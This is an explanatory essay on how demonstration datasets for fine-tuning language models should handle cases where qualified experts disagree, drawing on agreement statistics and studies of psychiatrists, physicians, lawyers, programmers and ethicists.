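# Whose Expertise Should a Demonstration Dataset Encode When Experts Disagree?

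## What a demonstration is and how expert disagreement enters the data

A large language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Developers then adapt it to answer questions and follow instructions the way they want. Much of that adaptation uses demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that a person has written or approved, and the developer trains the model to imitate the answer. When the prompts concern medicine, law, programming or ethics, developers often ask experts for the answers, and equally qualified experts often disagree. A disputed case is one on which qualified experts, working independently, give different answers. Whoever builds the dataset must decide which answer or answers the model will learn from, and that decision can be hard to see in the finished file.

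### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a language model on demonstrations, which raises the probability the model gives to the demonstrated answers. It is commonly the first stage of alignment (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026), followed by training on human preferences.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

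loss = −log p(answer | prompt) = −Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) defines the loss for a dataset as the average of this quantity over all its demonstrations. In natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. The largest contributions come from the expert's tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Training to reduce this loss makes the expert's solution "a likely completion to the prompt, token by token", as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) puts it.

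In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out that the target in this formula places probability 1 on the expert's token and 0 on all others at every position, as if no other continuation were right. Each update raises the score of the demonstrated token and lowers the score of every alternative in proportion to the alternative's current probability. A sentence that a second expert would have included therefore becomes less likely, even if nobody judged it wrong. If the dataset holds two conflicting answers to one prompt, the updates pull the model toward each of them. Xie and colleagues propose softening the target by leaving part of the probability on the expert's token and spreading the rest over plausible alternatives, but these alternatives come from the model itself and a second "teacher" model, not from other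 experts.

### Demonstrations beside other kinds of expert data

Experts provide several kinds of data for training and testing models, and most research on their disagreement concerns kinds other than demonstrations. OpenAI used nearly all of them to train and test its language model InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). It hired about 40 contractors, whose demonstrations went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts. For a larger set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt from best to worst. Each ranking shows which output is preferred in every pair, so a ranking of four yields six preference comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. For evaluation, the contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and gave yes-or-no labels, such as whether an answer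 gives harmful advice.

A scoring rubric is a more recent form. In *APTER* (2026), each query comes with a list of criteria. A judge model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum of the verdicts. Experts can then correct the score or the rubric. In one case, the weighted sum was 0.7 but the expert gave a score of 1, and traced the difference to a single badly defined criterion.

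An expert who gives a label, rating, comparison or rubric is reacting to something that already exists, and a colleague can react to the same thing. An expert who writes a demonstration has to decide the substance, the tone, what to warn about and what to leave out, all at once. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call this work production, as distinct from labelling and evaluation, and note that agreement is not necessarily a meaningful measure for it. Two good answers to the same question will rarely match word for word, so a count of exact matches would be close to zero and uninformative.

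Usually there is no second answer to compare. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that seven specialists in Islamic ethics, law and related fields built over about a year. It holds 2,782 answers to 2,546 prompts, so at least nine in ten prompts have exactly one answer. Roughly a fifth of the answers are model outputs that a specialist adopted unchanged, so the definition of a demonstration has to include answers that experts approved as well as those they wrote. Colleagues reviewed the answers, and the project dropped a small number of pairs on which reviewers could not reach enough consensus. A few prompts have alternative answers from the specialists. The rest have a single answer, and the finished file doesn't record whether anyone disagreed with it.

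The same project gives some evidence of expert disagreement that such a file doesn't show. Its three team leads, who had supervised the demonstrations, later compared pairs of model answers to 150 new prompts. For each pair, they judged that the first was better, the second was better, the two tied, or both failed. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.142 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. All three leads favoured the models trained on the new data over the baseline overall, so they disagreed about individual prompts rather than about which models were better. They were also judging model outputs rather than demonstrations, and some of the disagreement may come from differences in what each lead counted as a tie.

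Comparison data can also hide disagreement when cost limits how many people judge each comparison. For most comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's judgement. They list this as a limitation because repeated judgements would have helped them find the prompts on which contractors disagree. A second demonstration takes more work than a second judgement, because another expert has to write a whole answer instead of clicking on a preferred one.

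### Three psychiatrists and one message

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that he feels hopeless, and a developer asks three psychiatrists each to write the ideal reply. Psychiatrist A responds warmly and refers him to professional help. Psychiatrist B does much the same in different words. Psychiatrist C also refers him to help, but insists on stating that the assistant is an AI and not a professional.

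The scene is invented but modelled on a real dispute between two psychiatrists, documented in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). In the real dispute, though, the psychiatrists were rating replies that models had written. B's view is made up to give C a majority to oppose.

The dataset would contain a reply without a disclaimer if the developer had asked only A, and one with a disclaimer if the developer had asked only C. In either case, someone reading the dataset could not tell that there had been a choice to make.

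### Four sources of disagreement

Knowing why experts disagree helps in settling the dispute. Sandri and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, sorted disagreements over offensive tweets into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation teams, used similar categories and added annotators unsuited to the task. When all the annotators are qualified, the remaining causes are slips, missing information, unclear instructions and framework disagreement.

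A slip is a departure from what the expert would have written with more care. If B meant to include a crisis line and forgot, B will add it on a second reading, so there is a right answer that B can find with more work. Slips are not rare. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Asking the same person again is therefore a useful test, but Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that report one, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Training does not fully correct for slips. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on answers from smaller, error-prone ones. The larger models became more accurate than the smaller ones, but remained much less accurate than the same models trained on correct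 answers, because they had also learned to imitate the errors.

Experts sometimes disagree because they lack information, and would agree if they had it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that its targets have reclaimed, where whether a text containing it is hate speech depends on who wrote it. The three psychiatrists do not know whether their user is alone or has made a plan to harm himself, so each may be assuming different facts about him. Here too, there may be a right answer if someone can obtain the facts. A clinician would ask the user for them. Someone writing a single reply to a fixed prompt cannot learn the answers before writing, but can include the questions in the reply.

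Unclear instructions leave experts to guess what the developer wants. The same paper gives the example of a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", where one annotator marks Berlin as a place and another as an organisation because nobody told them how to label a city that stands for a government. In the psychiatrists' case, the developer may have forgotten to tell them that every page of the service already carries a notice that the assistant is an AI. If C would drop the disclaimer after learning this, the disagreement came from the missing information, not from psychiatry, and one question to the developer would have settled it.

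Framework disagreement comes from different professional or moral standards, and it remains after the other three kinds are resolved. Suppose C has read the instructions, knows about the notice, has the same facts as A, and still holds that a person who feels hopeless must hear from the assistant itself that it is not a professional. A trial might narrow the gap by showing that disclaimers drive people away or that users stop noticing them. But no trial can determine how much risk of mistaking software for a clinician is worth accepting to keep a distressed person in the conversation. More work will not produce a right answer to that question, at least not in the way it can supply a forgotten telephone number.

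In their table of remedies, Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions for both subjectivity and ambiguous instructions. Clearer instructions will make answers more uniform in both situations. But they resolve an unclear task by telling experts what the developer already wanted, whereas they resolve a framework disagreement by choosing one framework over the others. There is also a limit to what instructions can cover. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that for subjective tasks no set of rules can define the concept exhaustively and still fit the way people use it.

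Raw disagreement figures mix real disputes with errors and differences between equally acceptable answers, and a good part of a figure can come from the last two. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of labels for toxic comments, annotators reviewed the items on which they had differed. At first they had chosen exactly the same answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers they accepted as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. These are toxicity labels, not expert demonstrations, but accounting for equally correct answers matters even more for free text. A and B, for example, used different words but would each endorse the other's reply, while C would endorse neither.

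### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the share of cases on which two or more experts give the same judgement. It is simple to compute and easy to over-read, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. With P_o for observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

*Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that kappa is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

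Take two lawyers who each read the same 100 contract clauses and say whether each clause is enforceable. The numbers are invented.

| | Second lawyer: yes | Second lawyer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First lawyer: no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 clauses, so P_o is 0.70. The first lawyer says yes to 50% of the clauses and the second to 60%. If their answers were independent, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the clauses and both would say no to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so P_e is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the lawyers achieved two fifths of the possible agreement beyond chance.

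Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are. If each lawyer had said yes to 80 clauses and they had again agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 0.68 and kappa would fall to 0.06. Kappa also depends on the definition of chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, the simplest of which treats each rater's answer as the toss of a fair coin. Under that definition, kappa in the lopsided case would be 0.40 again. Variants such as Fleiss' kappa, which Sencar and colleagues used for their team leads, extend the idea to three or more raters.

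Ratings on a scale need a different measure, since a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. If ratings of replies had an ICC of 0.30, 30% of the variation would come from differences between the replies and the other 70% from differences between raters and from noise.

The ICC has more than one version, and the choice matters when one expert is consistently stricter. Suppose A scores three replies 3, 4 and 5, and C scores them 1, 2 and 3. The consistency version gives 1 because C is always exactly two points lower. The absolute-agreement version treats that difference as disagreement and gives 0.33. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a gap between the two figures as a sign of bias, meaning systematic error. Among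 experts, the cause may equally be a stricter professional standard.

The verbal grades attached to these numbers deserve some caution because they depend on the statistic and the convention used. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons read shoulder injuries, uses this scale but acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. Jafari and colleagues grade their ICC values by another convention, under which anything below 0.40 is "poor", so a value of 0.35 would be "fair" as a kappa on the first scale but "poor" as an ICC on the second.

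None of these figures shows why the experts disagree. The two lawyers might reach 0.40 because one was tired, or because the second has a lower threshold for calling a clause enforceable. In the table, 20 of the 30 disputed clauses go the same way, which weakly suggests different thresholds, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten if both directions were equally likely. High agreement doesn't prove quality either. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree because they all misread a concept the same way.

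### Ways of settling a disputed case

To measure agreement on demonstrations, a developer must first make the texts comparable, for example by checking whether each reply contains a disclaimer. A and B match on that question and C differs from both, so one of the three pairs of psychiatrists agrees. The developer still has to choose what to put in the file, and there are five broad ways to do it.

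With a written standard, the developer tells the three psychiatrists in advance whether a good reply says that the assistant is an AI. Averaging combines their replies by a fixed rule. The developer might take a majority vote, which discards C's disclaimer, or train on all three replies. Selection keeps or favours the work of some experts, perhaps C's because C has treated more suicidal patients, or drops the case. In adjudication, a fourth psychiatrist rules on the disclaimer, or the three discuss it until they agree. The developer can also keep all three replies and record which standard each follows, so that the dataset shows their disagreement.

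## How far clinicians, lawyers and programmers agree

How often experts disagree, and so how often a dataset builder has to settle a dispute, varies a good deal between professions and tasks. Most of the evidence again comes from experts who rated, labelled or accepted existing work, so it only partly applies to written demonstrations.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI replies

The dispute over disclaimers described earlier comes from a larger experiment by Jafari and colleagues. They invented messages from users with mental health problems, varying the severity of the condition and how openly the user described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts, for a total of 360 replies. The prompts covered situations where a bad reply could cause a specific harm, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts, going along with a delusion or punishing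 behaviour linked to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice replies and discussing their disagreements, and then each worked alone. They produced 8,640 scores in total, and each then gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

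| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

The ICC is the absolute-agreement version for a single rater, so it falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another. Krippendorff's alpha is a chance-corrected measure that is interpreted much like kappa. Every ICC is below 0.40, in the "poor" range. The ICC over all factors together was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICC, but only to 0.556 on active listening and 0.223 on boundaries.

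The boundaries factor measures how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), while Rater A spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. A constant gap between the psychiatrists' scores is enough to make alpha negative, even if they didn't rank the replies in opposite orders. If A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, their scores for the same reply would always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would match about half the time. Alpha would be close to −1, although neither rater had ranked any reply above another.

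The three also differed in strictness across the rest of the scores. A's average was 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64, and A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. If they had applied the same standard with only random errors, their averages would have been much closer.

Disagreement also varied with the subject. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance of the three psychiatrists' scores from their mean. It was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, 0.602 for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, and 0.461, the lowest, for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues find it striking that the psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD, because clinicians have clearer safety rules for suicide. But the differences are small. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 would give a distance of 0.44, so in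 a typical case one psychiatrist's score was a little over one point away from the other two. If the researchers had picked suicide and ADHD in advance, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about 2% of the time. With ten subjects to compare, those near the top and bottom of the ranking can easily differ that much by chance.

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different idea of a good reply. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most harmless replies even if they offered little help. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Rater C wanted replies that fitted the user's culture and circumstances. Because an AI cannot know these, C gave high boundary scores only to replies that explicitly said they came from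 an AI and not a professional. On boundaries, A required only that a reply not pose as therapy and that it point to professional help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because of these frameworks, not because of errors, and doubt that more discussion would have led them to agree. The case is strongest for boundaries, where C's rule almost fully explains C's scores. It is weaker elsewhere, because the psychiatrists explained their scores after giving them, and people can find coherent reasons for scores that were partly careless. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so it is unknown how consistently each one scored.

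Jafari and colleagues also treat the two harm factors inconsistently. They describe every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but they take C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on harm as signs that C saw more danger than the others. If a 5 meant safe, C found the replies safe but thought they included too little about their limits. That would be a different framework from the one Jafari and colleagues describe.

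Each framework also comes from one psychiatrist, and a sample of three, all trained in the United States, cannot show how common any of these views is in the profession. The psychiatrists judged single replies, not conversations. How much they disagreed also depended on which model wrote the reply. On boundaries, the average distance between scores was 0.921 for GPT-5's replies and 0.758 for Grok-4's, the next highest. Figures from one model's replies may therefore not hold for another's, and may hold even less for replies that psychiatrists write themselves.

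### Physicians and yes-or-no criteria

A much larger set of judgements points to a different cause. They come from HealthBench, a dataset OpenAI built to test medical AI, for which physicians read a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, and say whether the reply meets the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two judges.

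Physicians agreed on 77.5% of the cases. However, they said yes 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, so kappa is roughly 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then split up the variation in the yes-or-no labels. They attributed 2.4% of it to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, which left 81.8% at the level of the individual case. The 2.4% reflects only how much physicians differ in how often they say yes overall. A physician who is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about tone could come out as average, and those particular views would then fall into the 81.8%, along with accidental errors.

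The 81.8% also includes some agreement between physicians. The statistical model has no separate term for the case, so a reply that both physicians approve and a reply that both reject add to the same remainder. With two judges giving yes-or-no labels, half the dispute rate approximates the variance within cases, which is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or 62%. The judges share the other 38% of the variation. The criterion accounts for 15.8 points of that, and the remaining 22 or so, over a quarter of the 81.8%, are differences between cases on which physicians agreed.

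Even so, consistently harsh or lenient physicians explain very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual records, the dispute rate changed by 0.06 percentage points. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other.

The clearest cause of disagreement identified was missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had recorded in a separate exercise what kind of uncertainty the user's message involved.

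| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases disputed | Odds of a dispute, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Most disagreement between physicians in HealthBench has no known cause. Messages with missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a dispute, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. But these categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria that expressed a value judgement drew somewhat more disputes than factual ones, but this difference explains only about 1% of the variation.

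Some of the disagreement is probably inconsistency within each physician. Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this because no physician judged the same case twice, but they cite a study in which pathologists re-reading borderline breast biopsy slides matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

### Why the two studies point to different causes

One reason is the form of the question. A five-point scale for boundaries leaves each psychiatrist to decide what counts as a clear statement of limits. If the question had been whether the reply included a statement that it came from an AI, A and C would have had little to disagree about, since C noticed that only a few did. A yes-or-no criterion settles part of the dispute in advance, because its writer has already decided what a good reply should contain. If HealthBench's physicians have competing frameworks, some of the conflict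 would have arisen when people chose the criteria and would not appear in the judgements.

The two teams also looked for causes of disagreement in different ways. Jafari and colleagues interviewed their raters, so they could discover frameworks, but they had no record of which prompts lacked important information. Borgohain and Mariathas had that record but did no interviews. Their category of genuine medical ambiguity covers questions that medical evidence does not settle, which is different from disagreement between frameworks. Two physicians with different values can agree that a good reply to such a question should admit the uncertainty. HealthBench's criteria on hedging had the lowest dispute rate of any group, at 19.2%, which fits this reading. The finding that medical ambiguity has no effect is therefore weak evidence about whether values do.

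Both causes may well be present in both datasets. Rater B told the interviewers that scoring a reply meant imagining the person who would receive it, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. This missing information about the recipient could make two psychiatrists with the same framework look as if they had different ones. In HealthBench, a physician whose framework matters only in certain situations would hardly affect the 2.4%.

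Agreement also depends on the subject. Psychiatrists often disagree about patients they have met in person. In field trials of DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder, according to figures that Jafari and colleagues cite. HealthBench covers all of medicine, including many questions with firmer answers.

The two studies suggest different things for someone commissioning demonstrations to try. Adding the user's age, history and circumstances to the prompt should remove some disputes, but it would not have changed C's view that a reply must say it comes from an AI.

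### What physicians put in their own answers

Ratings of existing replies don't measure how much experts would differ if they wrote the replies themselves. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) offer some of the most direct evidence in *ClinConsensus*. They built a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria that physicians wrote for it. To find out how many criteria a competent answer meets, they asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians then checked the answers against the criteria.

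One group of qualified physicians wrote answers that met 34% of the criteria another group had listed for a good answer, or about 10 out of 30 per case. The middle half of the answers met between 6 and 14.

The physicians' omissions do not show that they disagreed. Thirty criteria are a lot to cover, and many of the physicians would probably have accepted the missing ones on seeing them. But in supervised fine-tuning, omitting a point has the same effect as rejecting it, because either makes the model less likely to include the point in its answers.

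Physicians were more consistent when they checked answers. Groups of 90 and 45 physicians judged the same replies from 11 models, giving 82,500 matched judgements. Zheng and colleagues report a mean macro-F1 of 0.772. This measure averages how well the groups match on the criteria that replies met and on those they missed. Each group said yes about half the time, so the score corresponds to raw agreement of around 77% and a kappa of about 0.54. Raw agreement is almost the same as in HealthBench, but kappa is much higher because two people answering at random would agree on only half of these judgements. The groups often split over plausible replies that left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or what follow-up the patient needed.

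### Lawyers

Published agreement figures for legal data are higher than the psychiatrists'. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) summarises Braun's 2023 review of 29 publications that used annotated legal data for machine learning. Average agreement was 0.76 for Cohen's kappa (which compares two annotators), 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.677 for Krippendorff's alpha. No publication had an alpha above 0.78. Braun found that most publications gave little or no account of the annotation process, often only a statement that a legal expert had done the work.

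The averages include only publications that reported an agreement figure, and researchers whose annotators agreed poorly have less reason to publish one. If a publication does not describe its annotation process, readers also cannot tell whether kappa is high because the labels were easy, the annotators were well trained, or someone settled disputes before calculating it.

The same article describes an experiment with fuller documentation. After more than ten rounds of training, eight third-year law students labelled parts of 200 provisions of EU legislation. They worked in groups of two or three, and each group had its own set of labels. The students then learned where they had disagreed, but not what the others had written, and could change their own labels.

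| What the students had to find | Kappa at first | Kappa after a second look |
|---|---|---|
| References to other legal texts | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Quantities | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| If-then statements | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Text of exceptions | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Rereading the text was a rough test of whether the students had disagreed because of slips. Much of their disagreement over exceptions disappeared, so they had probably overlooked or mislabelled things the first time. Disagreement over obligations changed little, and disagreement over if-then statements grew slightly. But the students were only labelling what a text contains. A practising lawyer writing an answer for a client must also judge which risks matter and what to advise, which the experiment does not cover.

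*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the quality of a legal answer. Its benchmark consists of law exams from the University of Zurich. Three experts with Swiss master's degrees in law and finished or ongoing doctorates independently scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. The correlation between two experts averaged 0.70, which is good agreement about which answers are better.

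But correlation, like the consistency version of the ICC, ignores differences in strictness. The experts' scores differed by 1.95 points on average, and their weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, was 0.49. Fan and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is only "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. Because this kappa behaves much like an absolute-agreement ICC, it is fairest to compare the lawyers' 0.49 with the psychiatrists' 0.27.

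The lawyers still agreed more. Part of the difference may come from the material, since the ICC and this kappa both rise when the answers vary more in quality. Exam questions are also unusual legal problems because they are written with a solution in mind. Each open question in the benchmark has a reference answer and guidance on the reasoning a good answer should follow.

### Programmers

Programmers are a useful comparison because they can run tests on their work. If tests decided what counts as good code, experienced developers should accept most code that passes. The research organisation METR examined this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three open-source projects. They reviewed AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes, meant to fix known problems.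 METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted months or years before and that passed all the relevant tests. It did not tell the maintainers where any change came from.

The maintainers accepted about 68% of the 47 human changes, but with so small a sample, the underlying rate could plausibly lie between about 55% and 81%. They thought the rejected changes were close to acceptable, and on average they judged the human changes to be 90% of the way to acceptance. METR takes this as a sign that personal judgement affects the last step.

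The 68% compares maintainers' judgments today with the project's past decisions. It is not inter-rater agreement in the sense used so far, because no two maintainers judged the same change. Standards may have changed since the original decisions. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks and knew less about an old problem than a reviewer would have at the time. Each of these could lower the figure even if any two maintainers would agree today.

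Tests and maintainers mostly agreed about changes that failed the tests. METR had maintainers review AI-written changes that had failed on 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. The sample is small and not random, but the result fits the rest of the study, in which maintainers were stricter than the tests and turned down many AI-written changes that passed, in some cases because the code did not follow the project's standards.

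Reviewers also differ over how much explanation they want once the tests have passed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey of how willing code reviewers would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing when an AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. The AI question was worded differently and always came second, which probably exaggerates the gap. Even so, the effect went in different directions for different reviewers, and there was no evidence that experience changed it.

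Programmers sometimes disagree about code for reasons unrelated to what it does. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. Some maintainers gave technical reasons, such as code that would not build. Others refused to review AI-written code on principle, or said only that the change looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of the requests without comment. Because the study covers requests that maintainers had already marked, it cannot show how many other maintainers would have accepted the same code. It does show that test results would not change some maintainers' views about what belongs in a project.

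### What the professions share and where they differ

One study applies the same measure to all three professions. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. Experts from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without labels, and said which was better or that the two tied. A comparison took over an hour on average. If a preference for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, the agreement between two experts is

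agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Two experts score 0 if they prefer opposite pieces of work and 0.5 if only one of them sees a tie. Average agreement was 70.8%, not corrected for chance. Two experts from the same pool who answered at random would score at least 50%, so the corrected figure can be no higher than about 0.42. In a separate check, other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. Vague instructions probably explain only part of the disagreement, as experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified.

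Patwardhan and colleagues report agreement by model, not by occupation, so GDPval cannot show whether lawyers agree more than nurses or programmers. Experts agreed more about the work of weaker models, which was easier to tell apart from a professional's. In HealthBench, physicians similarly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over those in between, although the arithmetic of yes-or-no labels produces some of that pattern by itself. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed on 75% of slides overall and 48% of borderline ones.

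Two demonstrations by qualified experts are likely to be close in quality, and experts agree least when the answers they compare are close. A dataset builder who asks colleagues to choose the better of two good demonstrations can therefore expect less agreement than studies of answers of mixed quality suggest.

The professions differ in how they can settle a dispute. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, but psychiatrists have no test as quick. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Rater A worried that a reassuring reply might delay treatment for years, an effect that no one scoring the reply could see. Some medical disputes do have checkable answers, such as whether a dose is safe, and the physicians' yes-or-no criteria include many points of that kind.

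Written rules help lawyers agree most when the task is to find something the text states outright. The students rarely disagreed about references to other laws, but they disagreed more often about what counts as an obligation. A rule can also require an answer to include a particular element, whatever the expert would prefer. Lawyers who follow the rule can still disagree about how cautious the advice should be, just as programmers can disagree about whether code that passes its test is readable enough to keep.

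Researchers have found that members of the same profession can disagree about aims. Psychiatrists disagree over how an AI should present itself, and software maintainers disagree over whether their projects should accept any AI-written code. A single demonstration can combine a contested question like these with questions that have firm answers. For example, a reply about a medicine may include a dose that experts can check, a warning that regulations require, and advice about whether to see a doctor, on which experts differ. A dataset builder could infer very little about agreement on the advice from high agreement on the dose.

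## Whether ethicists have an expertise to encode

Ethicists mostly work on questions whose answers nobody can look up the way a doctor looks up a dose. Hospitals and regulators still appoint philosophers to ethics committees, and AI researchers have started paying philosophers to write data. Whether an ethicist's demonstration deserves more weight than anyone else's depends on what training in ethics makes a person better at.

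*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate an ethicist. A medical ethicist considered situations a doctor might face, such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and said which response was right. MedEthEx derived a rule that reproduced all her judgements and applied it to new cases. It needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Its output was a prediction of one person's advice, which is useful only if that person's advice is good.

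### What training in ethics could improve

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known case for moral expertise in a short 1972 essay, "Moral Experts". He was arguing against the dominant view of the time, that moral philosophers "have no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong, as C. D. Broad put it (quoted in Singer 2015, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*). Singer defended their expertise without claiming that they have such information. He said they are trained to spot bad inferences, understand moral concepts and the logic of moral argument, and can spend their working lives on moral questions while other people cannot.

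An ethicist's command of arguments and distinctions is the skill that looks most like expertise in other professions. For example, the doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. An ethicist who knows the doctrine can explain why giving a dying patient a painkiller that may shorten life might differ from giving a drug in order to kill. A colleague who rejects the doctrine can still check whether the explanation states it correctly and whether the conclusion follows.

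Ethicists can also notice when judgements are inconsistent. Singer points out that most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most do not condemn someone who fails to give a similar sum that would save a child in a poor country. He argues that attempts to reconcile these two judgements fail, but he also says that someone could become consistent by deciding that it is not wrong to leave the child in the pond. Consistency doesn't determine which judgement to give up, so two ethicists could each be perfectly consistent and still disagree about every disputed case in a dataset.

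The stronger claim is that ethicists reach better verdicts. If they reason more carefully, know more of the relevant facts and contradict themselves less, it seems they should be right more often. This is the claim that critics of moral expertise attack, and a dataset builder needs it to be true whenever a demonstration ends in a recommendation.

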